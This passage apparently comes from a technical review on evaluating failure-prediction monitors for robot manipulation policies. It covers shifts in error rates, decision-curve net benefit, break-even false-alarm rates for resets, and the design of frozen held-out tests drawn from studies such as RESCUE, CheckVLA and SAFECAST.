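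A better policy has a different mix of failures. Suppose 100 of 1,000 rollouts fail. The monitor detects 95 percent of the 80 obvious failures and 45 percent of the 20 subtle ones, for a TPR of 0.85. Retraining then eliminates 60 of the obvious failures. The monitor now detects 28 of the remaining 40, so its TPR has fallen to 0.70 although the monitor itself is unchanged. It misses 12 failures, twice as many as expected under label shift. The failure rate estimated from the alarm share is also too low, at 3.2 percent instead of the true 4 percent.

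A more basic objection is that failure prediction often reverses the causal direction used to motivate label shift. Lipton and colleagues use the example of diseases, which cause the symptoms a classifier observes, and Godau and colleagues require users to verify this causal direction before applying their method. A monitor that detects a failure under way fits this pattern because, for example, a slip causes the strange image it observes. A monitor that predicts failure often observes a cause of the failure instead, such as a loose grip.

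The monitor from the previous section gives loose grips a 60 percent risk of failure and firm grips 10 percent. In this example, it raises an alarm on every loose grip. An improved gripper reduces loose grips from 500 to 100 per 1,000 rollouts, but each loose grip is just as likely to lead to failure as before.

| | 500 loose grips | 100 loose grips |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 35% | 15% |
| TPR | 0.86 | 0.40 |
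| FPR | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| PPV | 60% | 60% |

In this case, which statisticians call covariate shift, the PPV stays the same but the TPR and FPR change, the reverse of label shift. The monitor's probabilities are still right, so the odds correction would wrongly lower the predicted risk of a loose grip from 60 to 33 percent. Real changes are probably mixtures of the two shifts, so a change in the failure rate alone doesn't justify the correction.

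We can't tell from unlabelled alarms which kind of change has happened. If the first monitor's alarm share rises from 13.75 to 20 percent, the failure rate may have risen from 5 to 13 percent, or the FPR may have risen from 10 to 17 percent with no extra failures. Lipton and colleagues' test for a changed prevalence compares the classifier's outputs before and after, so it would react to either change. Comparing failure rate estimates from several score thresholds provides a partial check. Under label shift, the estimates should agree within sampling error, so a clear disagreement is evidence against label shift.

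A few labelled rollouts can help check whether the monitor's old FPR and TPR still hold, provided that its alarms did not interrupt them. New successes test the FPR and are the quickest to collect. If 7 of 20 draw an alarm, the old FPR of 0.10 is hard to believe, because it would produce 7 or more alarms only 0.2 percent of the time. Failures, which test the TPR, take longer to collect. At a 5 percent failure rate, a team needs about 200 rollouts to see ten. Catching only 5 of those ten would be strong evidence that the TPR is below 0.85, but catching 7 would not, so a fall to 0.70 could easily go unnoticed.

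The team can also label a sample of rollouts that triggered alarms to decide whether to apply the odds correction. In the loose-grip example, about 18 of 30 alarms would be correct under covariate shift and about 10 under label shift.

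## When acting on an alarm is worth its cost

If a monitor's alarms are right 31 percent of the time, whether acting on them is worthwhile depends on how much harm a needless intervention does and how much a useful one prevents.

### The risk at which intervening pays

Suppose a person can take over a rollout from the robot, and *p* is the probability that the rollout would fail without help. Taking over a rollout that would have failed gains *G*, compared with letting it fail. Taking over one that would have succeeded loses *L*. On average, taking over pays if

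*p* · *G* > (1 − *p*) · *L*, or equivalently *p* > *L*/(*L* + *G*).

The value on the right is the risk threshold, *p*ₜ. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives it in the same way for medical treatments. If a useful takeover saves four minutes and a needless one wastes one minute, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent.

The calculation also works backwards, from the threshold at which someone would act to the relative harm they assign to each error. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were 20 percent or more. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

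*G* has to reflect the chance that the response fails. If a firmer grip saves a slipping cup only half the time, and a saved cup is worth eight minutes, *G* is four minutes. The comparison also needs a calibrated probability. A conformal threshold set to allow 5 percent false alarms doesn't depend on *G* or *L*, so it would be the best point at which to intervene only by chance.

### Net benefit

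Vickers and Elkin turned this threshold into a measure of a whole monitor in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). With TP correct alarms and FP false alarms in *n* rollouts,

net benefit = TP/*n* − FP/*n* × *p*ₜ/(1 − *p*ₜ).

The weight *p*ₜ/(1 − *p*ₜ) equals *L*/*G*, so net benefit is measured in useful interventions per rollout. A monitor that never raises an alarm has a net benefit of 0, and one that always raises an alarm has a net benefit of π − (1 − π) × *p*ₜ/(1 − *p*ₜ), where π is the failure rate.

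Take the monitor with a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.10, and a risk threshold of 20 percent, which gives each false alarm a weight of 0.25:

| Failure rate | Monitor | Always intervening | Never intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4125 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.019 | −0.188 | 0 |
| 1% | −0.016 | −0.238 | 0 |

At a 5 percent failure rate, the monitor is worth 19 useful interventions per 1,000 rollouts. At 1 percent, the false alarms do more harm than the correct ones prevent, so the team would do better to ignore the monitor. A stricter alarm threshold might make it worth using if it removed a much larger share of the false alarms than of the correct ones.

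Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, gives a simpler way to read these results. Net benefit is positive exactly when the PPV is above the risk threshold. It beats always intervening exactly when the failure rate among rollouts without an alarm is below the threshold. For this monitor, both conditions hold at failure rates between 2.9 and 60 percent. Above 60 percent, a person should simply do the task. (If the response is a reset, "always intervene" is a meaningless reference, because the robot would never finish anything.)

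A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of risk thresholds, which helps when people disagree about how harmful each kind of error is. Vickers and colleagues plotted one using data from 740 men who had a prostate biopsy. At thresholds from about 10 to about 90 percent, using a statistical model to choose whom to biopsy had a higher net benefit than biopsying everyone or no one. They expected most men's thresholds to lie between 10 and 40 percent, so nobody had to settle on a single value. But Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary if the threshold isn't tied to the real harms and benefits of a specific action.

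### Repeated decisions within one rollout

*The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2026) points out that decision curves were a tool for a single decision. A monitor that runs at every replan makes perhaps twenty decisions per rollout. Their net benefits can't simply be added, because a useful intervention at step 40 may save far more than one at step 150, so the units differ. The paper shows that the net benefits of two treatments can be added only after weighting them by the relative value of each treatment. Even then, it assumes that the treatments don't interact, whereas successive alarms do, since a reset at step 40 removes every later decision.

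The robot can also wait and decide again, an option the two-action choice leaves out. Suppose a grip looks loose and the risk of failure is 40 percent, twice the threshold in the takeover example. Taking over now gains 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.0 minute on average. Suppose also that the monitor's output ten steps later will show for certain whether the grip holds. If a takeover would still save 3.5 minutes at that point, waiting gains 0.4 × 3.5 = 1.4 minutes on average, so waiting is better. If the delay cuts the saving to 2 minutes, waiting gains only 0.8, and the person should take over at once. A fixed threshold on the current risk doesn't account for how much more certain the prediction will soon be or how quickly delay reduces the time a takeover saves.

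Researchers in early classification of time series study the general form of this problem. In the survey *Early Classification of Time Series* (2024), the total cost is the cost of a wrong classification plus a cost of delay that usually grows with time. At each step, the system decides whether to classify now or wait, using only the data it has so far. *Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Cost Regimes* (2026) covers cases where the cost functions themselves change.

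*Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*, the report on a 2019 competition, describes a score for hourly predictions. It rewards early warnings in patients who develop sepsis, penalises late, missed and false ones, and adds up the results across all hours. Adding up hourly scores suits patients who stay under observation after a warning. A robot that resets after an alarm has no later steps to score, so a team should probably count only the first alarm in each rollout and value it according to when it came.

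### Counting only time: a robot that retries

Watson and Correll (2023) built an early model of this kind in *Optimal decision making in robotic assembly and other trial-and-error tasks*. Their robot arm pressed a bearing into a tight hole and retried until it succeeded, so the only loss was time. A network used the forces and torques at the wrist to predict whether an attempt would fail, and the robot abandoned the attempt when the network's confidence in failure exceeded 90 percent.

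Their positive class is success, so their terms need converting. Their false negative is an attempt that the robot abandons but that would have succeeded, which is a false alarm here. Their true negative is a correct alarm. A missed failure is either their false positive or a failure on which the network made no decision.

Let *S* and *F* be the average times of a successful and a failed attempt, and *A* the average time of an alarm. With failure as the positive class, the expected time to the first success is

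[*p*(1 − TPR) · *F* + (1 − *p*)(1 − FPR) · *S* + (*p* · TPR + (1 − *p*) · FPR) · *A*] / [(1 − *p*)(1 − FPR)],

where *p* is now the share of attempts that fail. The top is the average length of one attempt, and the bottom is the probability that an attempt ends in success. Without a monitor, the formula reduces to *S* + *F* · *p*/(1 − *p*), because each success follows *p*/(1 − *p*) failures on average.

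Watson and Correll's published formula differs in two ways. Its numerator includes an extra time step, a by-product of the Markov chain behind it. Its denominator omits failures without a verdict, so a monitor that never reached a verdict would appear to save time. Their formula for a robot without a monitor does not have this fault.

Suppose successes take 40 seconds, failures take 60, alarms come at 20 seconds, and the monitor has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10. If half of the attempts fail, the monitor cuts the average time to success from 100 to 73 seconds. If 10 percent fail, it saves only one second, from 46.7 to 45.7. If 5 percent fail, it adds 0.7 seconds.

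In the experiment, the robot completed the task 120 times without the monitor and 120 times with it. The average time fell about 18 percent, from 101.6 seconds without the monitor to 83.4 with it. (The abstract gives 101 and 81.) About half of the attempts without the monitor failed, because the team had added random errors to the starting position. The formula's predictions were within 3 percent of the measured times.

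The saving is less certain than the fit of the model. The times varied so much, with standard deviations of 105.5 and 69.7 seconds, that an approximate 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −4 to 41 seconds. Watson and Correll report a clearly significant difference, but only after dropping every task that the robot completed on its first attempt. Dropping these tasks probably overstates the saving, because a false alarm on a first attempt keeps in the comparison a task that would otherwise have been dropped, and such a task is usually shorter than one with a full failure.

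The model also requires that the robot can always try again. No part jammed or slipped from the gripper during an insertion, and the robot never collided with anything. Watson and Correll state that the formulas would no longer apply if such failures occurred.

### Returning to the same moment

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) compared responses by restarting simulated rollouts from saved states. It ran two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π₀.₅, on LIBERO tasks and on LIBERO-Plus, which adds disturbances. It saved the complete simulator and policy state every 8 or 10 steps in 1,562 rollouts, of which 262 failed.

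In each branch, the policy either continued from a saved state or resumed after a fixed recovery script. The script paused the arm, sometimes lowered it and opened the gripper, and then backed the arm away. Small random errors in the arm's movements made repeated branches differ. Each combination of state and response got 4 branches, or 16 if the result was close, for 128,340 in total. Replaying 3,000 branches as a check reproduced the robot's movements exactly each time.

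A state counts as recoverable under a response if a cautious estimate of the chance of success is at least 50 percent, so more than half of the branches must succeed. The table shows how many failed rollouts had at least one recoverable state.

| Policy and conditions | Failures | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable by the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Plus | 66 | 14 | 33 |
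| π₀.₅, LIBERO-Plus | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, moderate action noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, strong action noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

Whether a rollout can be recovered therefore depends on both its state and the response. On LIBERO-Plus, many OpenVLA-OFT rollouts failed if the policy carried on but could have succeeded if the arm first let go and backed off. With action noise, carrying on often worked, and the same scripted response made outcomes worse. Recovery also depends on the time remaining, because every branch had to finish within the original limit of 220 steps.

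For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, the last recoverable state came at step 44 in the median rollout if the policy simply continued, and at step 64 with the script. For each real monitor, more than half of the alarms came after the last state from which continuing would have worked, counting only rollouts that had both an alarm and such a state. Alarms at random times were also too late in about 73 percent of the recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures.

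The chance of recovery also doesn't always fall steadily. In 8 of 20 failures examined more closely, with 32 branches for each state and response, the script's success rate fell and then rose again by more than chance would explain. A search that assumes a single deadline for a useful emergency stop, like that of Shangguan and colleagues, could therefore go wrong.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CheckVLA*, define a deadline of this kind for a different response. When their monitor raises an alarm, the policy rewrites the rest of its current action chunk. The irreversibility time is the earliest time after which none of the rewrites they tested can restore success. An alarm is timely if it comes at or after the failure onset and the new actions can start before the irreversibility time. Rewriting takes three control steps, about 0.3 seconds. If the irreversibility time is step 30, an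 alarm at step 26 leaves enough time for the rewrite, but an alarm at step 28 is too late.

The monitor predicts how the scene should change under the planned actions and compares this with what the cameras then show. It raised timely alarms in 77.9 percent of rollouts that the team had disturbed, for example by pushing an object, and false alarms in 4.8 percent of successful rollouts. A version that ignored the planned actions raised timely alarms in 48.6 percent of the disturbed rollouts.

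### The break-even false-alarm rate

A reset works no matter how late it comes, so if failures do no damage, resetting early is valuable only for the time it saves. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues derive how many false alarms a monitor can raise in this case and still be worth using. The robot resets after every failure and tries again until it succeeds. A reset costs 1 and each step costs *c*. *S* and *F* are again the lengths of successes and failures, now measured in steps. *A* is the average step at which a correct alarm occurs, and *B* is the average step at which a false alarm occurs.

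A failed rollout needs a reset anyway, so a correct alarm saves only the remaining steps, *c*(*F* − *A*). A false alarm costs a reset and a whole new attempt, less the steps that the interrupted rollout still had to run. That comes to 1 + *C* − *c*(*S* − *B*), where *C* is the average cost of completing the task from a fresh start without a monitor:

*C* = *cS* + [*p*/(1 − *p*)] · (1 + *cF*).

The monitor breaks even when the savings from correct alarms, *p* · TPR · *c*(*F* − *A*), equal the losses from false ones, (1 − *p*) · FPR · [1 + *C* − *c*(*S* − *B*)]. Solving for the FPR gives

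break-even FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × TPR · *c*(*F* − *A*) / [1 + *C* − *c*(*S* − *B*)].

A team can take every input from ordinary logs, provided that the alarms didn't interrupt those rollouts.

Suppose a full rollout of 220 steps costs as much as a reset, so *c* is 1/220. Failures last 220 steps and successes last 110. The monitor detects 80 percent of failures, at step 110 on average, and its false alarms occur at step 55.

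| | 10% of rollouts fail | 40% of rollouts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to complete the task, *C* | 0.5 + 0.111 × 2 = 0.722 | 0.5 + 0.667 × 2 = 1.833 |
| Saved by a correct alarm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lost by a false alarm | 1 + 0.722 − 0.25 = 1.472 | 1 + 1.833 − 0.25 = 2.583 |
| Break-even FPR | 0.111 × 0.8 × 0.5/1.472 = 3.0% | 0.667 × 0.8 × 0.5/2.583 = 10.3% |

A monitor with the usual 5 percent false alarm rate would waste time with the better policy and save time with the worse one. In the table, *G* is 0.5 and *L* is 1.472 when 10 percent of rollouts fail, so the risk threshold for a reset is 1.472/1.972, or 75 percent, compared with 20 percent in the takeover example.

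The costs in RESCUE make resets even less attractive, because one reset costs as much as ten successful rollouts of median length. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues first calculated the break-even false-alarm rate for an ideal monitor that catches every failure at step 0. On LIBERO-Plus, it was 2.8 to 3.3 percent for OpenVLA-OFT, which failed 13.7 percent of the time, and 2.0 to 2.4 percent for π₀.₅, which failed 11.4 percent of the time. The exact value depends on when the false alarms occur and how long those rollouts would have lasted. The paper's headline range of 2.0 to 3.3 percent combines the two policies and applies only to these failure rates and costs.

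Real monitors catch fewer failures and catch them later, so resetting on their alarms is worthwhile only at an even lower false-alarm rate. One simple monitor tracks how long it has been since the gripper last moved more than a centimetre between replans. For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, it caught 88 percent of failures, at step 133 on average. At that detection rate and timing, resetting breaks even at a false-alarm rate of 1.0 percent, but the actual rate was 7.3 percent. About 66 percent of its alarms were correct (its PPV), and resetting would have needed about 93 percent to break even.

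Acting on this monitor's alarms raised the cost of each completed task by 0.084 resets (95 percent interval 0.029 to 0.139), or 28 percent. Acting on them was still worse than ignoring them when a median success was counted as half a reset instead of a tenth. A monitor modelled on SAFE did worse, adding 0.50 resets per task, because its false-alarm rate on new tasks averaged 26.5 percent instead of the intended 5 percent.

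Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also chose each alarm threshold to minimise cost on separate validation data. Five of the eight combinations of monitor and response then raised no alarms on the test data. None of the other three had a clearly lower cost than never intervening.

### Sixty-one favourable verdicts and none

To compare expected cost with ordinary evaluation, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues applied five measures of detection and timing to 15 combinations of a monitor and a test setting. Three measures were versions of AUROC, one combined accuracy with speed, and one counted alarms that came before the last recoverable state. They counted a result as favourable if its 95 percent interval lay entirely on the good side of a reference value, and 61 of the 75 results were favourable. By expected cost, no monitor was clearly better than never intervening in any of the 15 combinations.

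The contrast is real, but the two counts use references that are not equally hard to beat. For an AUROC, the reference is presumably chance, which is much easier to beat than a robot that already succeeds more than 85 percent of the time. When the reference for the cost comparison was instead random alarms raised at the same rate, 5 of the 15 passed. That reference is too easy to beat, since a deliberately reversed version of the no-movement monitor, which alarmed when the robot was making progress, beat it in all four of its settings.

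Elapsed time also inflated the favourable count. Every failure was a timeout at step 220, so rollout length alone had an AUROC of 1.000. The no-movement monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when it was scored on only the early part of each rollout. A rule that simply stopped the robot at step 168 nearly broke even, at 0.004 resets per task, because stopping that late rarely interrupts a success.

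These results can reasonably be read as a finding about resets, not about monitors in general, because the robots seldom failed, failures wasted only time, and the main response had a high cost. In three of the six evaluations where action noise made OpenVLA-OFT fail more often, the SAFE-style monitor had lower costs than never intervening. The largest reduction, 0.043 resets per task, came where 34 percent of rollouts failed. The 15 verdicts don't reflect these reductions, probably because that comparison used wider intervals to account for similarity between variants of the same task.

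### Damage, injury and the operator's time

Some failures, such as a dropped cup, cause damage, while others, such as a timeout, do not. If each failure causes damage worth *D* resets on average, and resetting after a correct alarm prevents a share *s* of that damage, then each correct alarm saves *c*(*F* − *A*) + *sD*. The cost *C* also rises by *D* · *p*/(1 − *p*), because every new attempt risks damage.

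Damage makes a monitor more valuable only if its alarms come early enough to prevent some of it. In the worked example with 10 percent failures, suppose the average damage is worth five resets. If the alarms prevent half of it, the break-even false-alarm rate rises from 3.0 to 13 percent. If every alarm comes after the cup has hit the floor, the rate falls to 2.2 percent, because a false alarm leads to a new attempt in which the robot may break something.

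This method is even harder to apply to injuries. If a team judged hitting a person to be 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the risk threshold for stopping would be about 0.01 percent. Checking a monitor's calibration at that level would take tens of thousands of rollouts, and the factor of 10,000 would be a guess. Teams would do better to control the risk of injury with measures that work without the monitor, such as force limits and a separate emergency stop, and use this method for the remaining risks.

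Net benefit also weights every false alarm equally, which is wrong when several robots share one operator. Suppose each robot attempts 60 rollouts an hour and each alarm takes the operator two minutes. The monitor with a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.10 raises about eight alarms an hour per robot when 5 percent of rollouts fail, so one person can look after three robots. With a fourth robot, alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. Robots then stand idle, and the operator reaches some failures too late to prevent them. Cutting the failure rate to 1 percent lets the operator look after only one more robot, because most of the alarms were already false. To free the operator's time, the team needs to reduce the false-alarm rate or find a response that doesn't need a person.

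### Cheaper responses than a reset

A milder response to alarms lowers the risk threshold, which can make the same monitor worth using. In RESCUE, responding to alarms with the recovery script instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13. On LIBERO-Plus, this still didn't clearly beat never intervening, but the script was crude and made the same movements whatever had gone wrong.

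If only task success matters, the threshold depends on two rates. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, define the recovery rate *r* as the share of failures that the intervention turns into successes, and the disruption rate *d* as the share of successes that it turns into failures. Intervening raises the success rate if

*p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*).

In one study, a second model predicted when language-model agents would fail and interrupted them as they answered questions or acted in text-based environments. The predictor's AUROC was 0.94, yet on one question-answering test the interruptions lowered one agent's success rate by about 26 percentage points. That agent lost track of what it was doing when interrupted, and better failure prediction would not have prevented this.

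Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot that runs about 50 tasks with and without the intervention. On simulated household tasks, their pilot gave a recovery rate of 12 percent and a disruption rate of 56 percent, which means intervening helps only if the agent fails more than 82 percent of the time. The agent failed 89 percent of the time, so the pilot predicted a gain, and the full test showed a gain of 2.8 points. However, the disruption rate came from very few tasks, because the agent succeeded in only about one in ten. A team whose robot policy rarely fails would instead struggle to estimate the recovery rate.

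Liu, Sun and colleagues measured how often their rewritten plans saved or spoiled a rollout by restoring the simulator to the moment of the alarm. The rewrite saved 16.9 percent of the rollouts that would otherwise have failed and spoiled 2.8 percent of those that would have succeeded. Acting on an alarm therefore raises the success rate if more than 2.8/(16.9 + 2.8), or 14 percent, of alarmed rollouts would fail. A monitor whose alarms are right 31 percent of the time is accurate enough for this response, but far from accurate enough for a costly reset. The team had disturbed these rollouts on purpose, so the 14 percent threshold may not apply to failures that arise naturally.

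An intervention can also help just by giving the robot another try. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of failure prediction for coding agents, therefore recommends comparing actions at equal numbers of attempts. In a similar comparison in CheckVLA, across 50 simulated kitchen tasks, a robot that replanned on a fixed schedule succeeded 27.6 percent of the time, while one that replanned when the monitor raised an alarm succeeded 31.5 percent of the time. The two made almost the same number of calls to the policy per rollout (10.1 and 10.0, respectively), so the extra 3.9 points came from replanning at better moments.

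## Freezing a monitor and testing it on later or external data

A break-even rate or net benefit depends on error rates measured on past rollouts. It applies to next month's rollouts only if the monitor's error rates on them are about the same. To find out, the team has to freeze the monitor, collect rollouts that were not used to build it, and score the monitor on them once.

### What to fix before the first test rollout

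Freezing a monitor means fixing much more than its weights. For a monitor that adds up its latest three scores, like the one in the peg example, the list might read:

| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Policy version | Exact checkpoint, and the number of actions executed per plan |
| Sensors | Camera model, position, resolution and frame rate |
| Preprocessing | Cropping, resizing, image encoder and its batch size |
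| Monitor weights | One file, identified by its hash |
| Score aggregation | Sum of the latest three scores |
| Threshold | 1.2 |
| Alarm rule | The first crossing raises the alarm |
| Labels | Success test, time limit, and who marks failure onsets |
| Exclusions | Hardware faults only, logged before anyone looks at the scores |
| Primary metric | Share of failures with an alarm at or before onset |
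| Smallest useful effect | Five points more than a clock at the same false-alarm rate |
| Minimum class counts | Ten failures and ten successes in every task |

If an item is left open, someone can choose it after seeing the results. The alarm rule alone can change those results substantially. In *VLA-Scope*, a monitor for OpenVLA flags 71 percent of failures and 13 percent of successes if an alarm requires a risk above 0.5 at step 60. If a risk above 0.5 at any step from 10 to 60 counts as an alarm, the monitor flags 84 percent of failures and 51 percent of successes with the same scores.

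Software changes meant only to speed up a monitor can also change its alarms. When Li and colleagues passed images through their encoder one at a time instead of in batches, one of 1,920 alarm decisions flipped, a harmless difference.

The team should base the smallest useful effect on the downsides of acting on an alarm. Without this threshold, a trivial gain can look like a success if the test is large enough. The team should also give someone outside the project a hash of the frozen files (a short fingerprint that changes if any file does), so that it can later prove what it froze and when.

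### Settings chosen on the test data

Suppose a team tries 20 monitor settings that each detect 70 percent of failures, and tests them on ten failed rollouts. If their errors are independent, the top-scoring setting will appear to detect 94 percent on average, or about 79 percent with 100 failed rollouts. Real settings make many of the same errors, so the inflation is usually smaller.

The published FIPER results contain some of this inflation. The procedure picks the window length and threshold type with the best time-weighted accuracy (TWA) across tasks, and Li and colleagues confirmed in the code that it computes TWA on the test rollouts. They split those rollouts in half, chose the settings on one half and scored them on the other, then swapped the halves and averaged the scores.

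TWA fell by 0.040 on average and by 0.153 on Pretzel, which has only 20 test rollouts. FIPER's original TWA on Pretzel was 0.176 above that of a monitor that never raises an alarm, so most of its apparent advantage disappeared. Balanced accuracy fell by only 0.003, probably because nobody had used it to choose the settings. The correction may be slightly too harsh, since settings chosen on half the data are less reliable than settings chosen on all of it.

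The same study includes a test of forecasts of gripper movement, a different problem from failure prediction. On development data, an extra cue reduced the error of the accepted forecasts by 0.177 mm. With the forecasting model and selection procedure fixed, the reduction was 0.059 mm on 2,394 episodes set aside for testing, and its interval included zero.

### What each split holds out

"Held-out data" can mean anything from another attempt at the same task on the same afternoon to another factory a year later. The splits below are listed roughly from the smallest change to the largest.

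| New in the test | Usually unchanged | Weakness it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | Tasks, starting layouts, policy, robot | The monitor has memorised single rollouts |
| Resets | Tasks, policy, robot | It recognises starting layouts |
| Tasks | Policy, robot, cameras | It knows only one task's failures |
| Visual shifts | Policy, robot, often the tasks | Its scores depend on lighting, background or camera angle |
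| Policy version | Robot, cameras, tasks | It depends on one network's activations or habits |
| Robot or site | Sometimes the policy | It depends on one arm, camera mount or labelling team |
| Later months | Site, usually the robot | It cannot cope with wear, seasons, new stock and updates |

A monitor can pass a test low in the table and fail one higher up. For example, testing at a site with a new arm but only familiar tasks does not show how well the monitor works on new tasks.

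A random split of old logs tests a monitor on new episodes, but mostly under conditions it saw in training. Suppose a lamp fails on the seventh day of data collection and most rollouts in the dark then fail. A random split puts dark rollouts in both the training and test data, so a monitor that has learned to predict failure whenever it is dark scores well. The same monitor would predict poorly the following month, once the lamp is fixed and the gripper pads are worn.

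Splitting old logs by date, such as training on January to June and testing on July to September, is better than splitting them at random because the test data come after the training data. But the developers may already have looked at the later months when they chose features, labels and exclusions. A temporal holdout avoids this problem because its rollouts are collected after the team freezes the monitor.

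Some of the changes that happen over months can be simulated, but others are unexpected. A supplier may change its packaging, a camera driver may update itself, new operators may place the objects differently, or reviewers may gradually become stricter about what counts as success. These changes also overlap. In simulated tests in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026), a self-adjusting threshold kept false alarms near the target under single changes, such as dimmer light or worn gripper fingers, but not when the light and the objects changed together.

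A monitor can work for a year at the site where it was built and fail on its first day elsewhere, so it also needs testing on external data. If a team with logs from site A runs the frozen monitor at both site A and site B over the next three months, a drop in performance at both sites points to time or an update as the cause, and a drop only at B points to a difference between the sites.

### New episodes: two frozen tests of a camera signal

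Li and colleagues ran the two most careful tests of frozen monitors, both in simulation with the GR00T N1.7 policy. They tested whether camera images help predict failure when a monitor already has the robot's position and actions. They fitted three classifiers on earlier rollouts: one with only the task and the elapsed time, one that added position and actions, and one that also added a measure of how unfamiliar the current image looked. The main measure was the AUROC among rollouts still running at a quarter of the time limit, averaged over tasks. They set 0.02 as the smallest useful gain in AUROC from the images and required at least five successes and five failures in every task.

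The first test had 416 new episodes on four tasks, and it failed the class-count rule. When putting away an eggplant, the policy usually succeeded quickly or not at all. Of 128 episodes, 68 had succeeded by the quarter mark, and only four of the other 60 succeeded later. Li and colleagues therefore reported that the main question had no valid answer. They did not add episodes or drop the task. With images, the AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.726, but the interval for the gain, −0.005 to 0.028, included both zero and the target.

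A team can reduce the risk of such a result by planning a test that should produce more outcomes of the rarer kind in each task. If it expects six, chance alone will leave it with fewer than five about 29 percent of the time. If it expects ten, the risk is about 3 percent.

The second test had 1,248 new episodes on two tasks, moving a carrot and moving a spoon. Images raised the AUROC from 0.7717 to 0.7752. The interval for this gain of 0.0035 was 0.0007 to 0.0062, so the gain was probably real, but it was far below the 0.02 target. With images, the monitor correctly ranked about 35 more of every 10,000 pairs of a failure and a success. Images helped slightly on the spoon task and hurt slightly on the carrot task.

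The result is strong evidence against this image measure on these two tasks, but weaker evidence about cameras in general, because a better use of the images might have added more and the policy's actions already reflect the camera images. The episodes also reused 24 fixed starting configurations per task, so the test did not cover new layouts.

The public timestamp can't prove that the team froze its plan before the test, which is a small gap in the record. The file describing the plan existed before the test began, but the team uploaded the matching version of its code only afterwards. The first launch crashed before producing any episodes. The team disclosed the crash and changed only the software infrastructure before restarting.

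### New tasks and altered scenes

In *VLA-Scope*, OpenVLA attempted ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks under seven kinds of alteration, including a moved camera, changed lighting, image noise and reworded instructions. Of the 1,400 altered rollouts, 751 succeeded and 649 failed. The researchers tested the monitor on each task after fitting it on the other nine.

The AUROC was 0.685 after 10 actions, 0.768 after 30 and 0.850 after 60. All 1,400 rollouts were still running at each of these points, so rollout length did not affect the comparison.

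The held-out tasks are similar to the training tasks. Every LIBERO-Spatial task is to put a black bowl on a plate, and the main difference is where the bowl starts. Training also included all seven kinds of alteration, but 27.5 percent of rollouts failed with a changed layout and 77.5 percent with a moved camera. Using only the predicted kind of alteration to predict failure gave an AUROC of 0.674. That prediction could not identify a kind of alteration absent from training. The policy and simulator were also the same throughout.

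The test also left out VLA-Scope's first check, which in use limits scoring to rollouts whose first image and instruction look altered. That check missed 216 of the 1,400 rollouts, including 45 that failed, but the AUROC of 0.850 still includes scores for those 216. Each task also had its own fitted monitor, so the result evaluates a method of building monitors, and a team would still need to test the single monitor it installs.

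*SAFECAST* tests new kinds of alteration more directly. It adds "contrast sets", which are rollouts that the policy repeats after a deliberate change to the scene or instruction, to the data for training and calibrating a SAFE monitor. In simulation, the contrast sets used extra objects and reworded instructions, while the test used LIBERO-Plus, which also changes the camera, the lighting and the robot's starting position. On a real Franka arm, the contrast sets included clutter and some new objects, so they overlapped more with the test conditions. The policy was the same in training and testing.

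The contrast sets improved F1 in all four settings, averaged over nine thresholds:

| Setting | Always alarming | SAFE | SAFE with contrast sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π₀, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π₀-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

With π₀ on the real robot, a monitor that always raised an alarm would have had a higher F1 than either version of SAFE at its best tested threshold. The comparison favours constant alarms because more than half of the rollouts failed, but it still makes the improvement less impressive. The paper's AUROC values are also on an unusual scale. They cover only the part of the curve that the tested thresholds reached, so constant alarms score 0 instead of 0.5.

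Some reported *p*-values are below one in ten billion, although calibration for π₀ on the real robot used only 23 successes. The statistical tests compared 30 random seeds, which are repeated fits and splits of a limited set of rollouts. More seeds would make the *p*-values smaller without adding evidence about new rollouts.

Pooling a wider range of visual and language changes generally gave worse results than using only extra objects and reworded instructions. The paper states that performance may still drop under changes outside the contrast sets, and that the method does not restore the conformal guarantee.

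### Other policies, robots and months

Zhang and colleagues trained their world-model monitor on rollouts of one policy, π₀-FAST, and tested it on another, OpenVLA, where its AUROC was 0.64. They attribute such drops in performance to differences in how the policies behave. Some policies fail after missing the first object, while π₀.₅ may pick up the second one and then return for the first. A monitor trained on policies that fail after a miss may classify this recovery as a failure.

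They also report a balanced accuracy of 0.90 for the same test, which is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.64, because a constant threshold with that balanced accuracy implies an AUROC of at least 0.80 for the same scores. Either the two figures were computed from different scores or the threshold changes over time. On LIBERO, a changing threshold may benefit from rollout length.

Liu and colleagues trained their monitor, ReAP, on seven LIBERO-10 tasks and tested it on the other three, but set the threshold using separate rollouts of those three. This tests whether the scores carry over to new tasks, but not whether the old threshold does. A team using this procedure would need labelled rollouts of every new task before switching the monitor on. Their test on a second policy was stricter because they adapted neither the scores nor the threshold.

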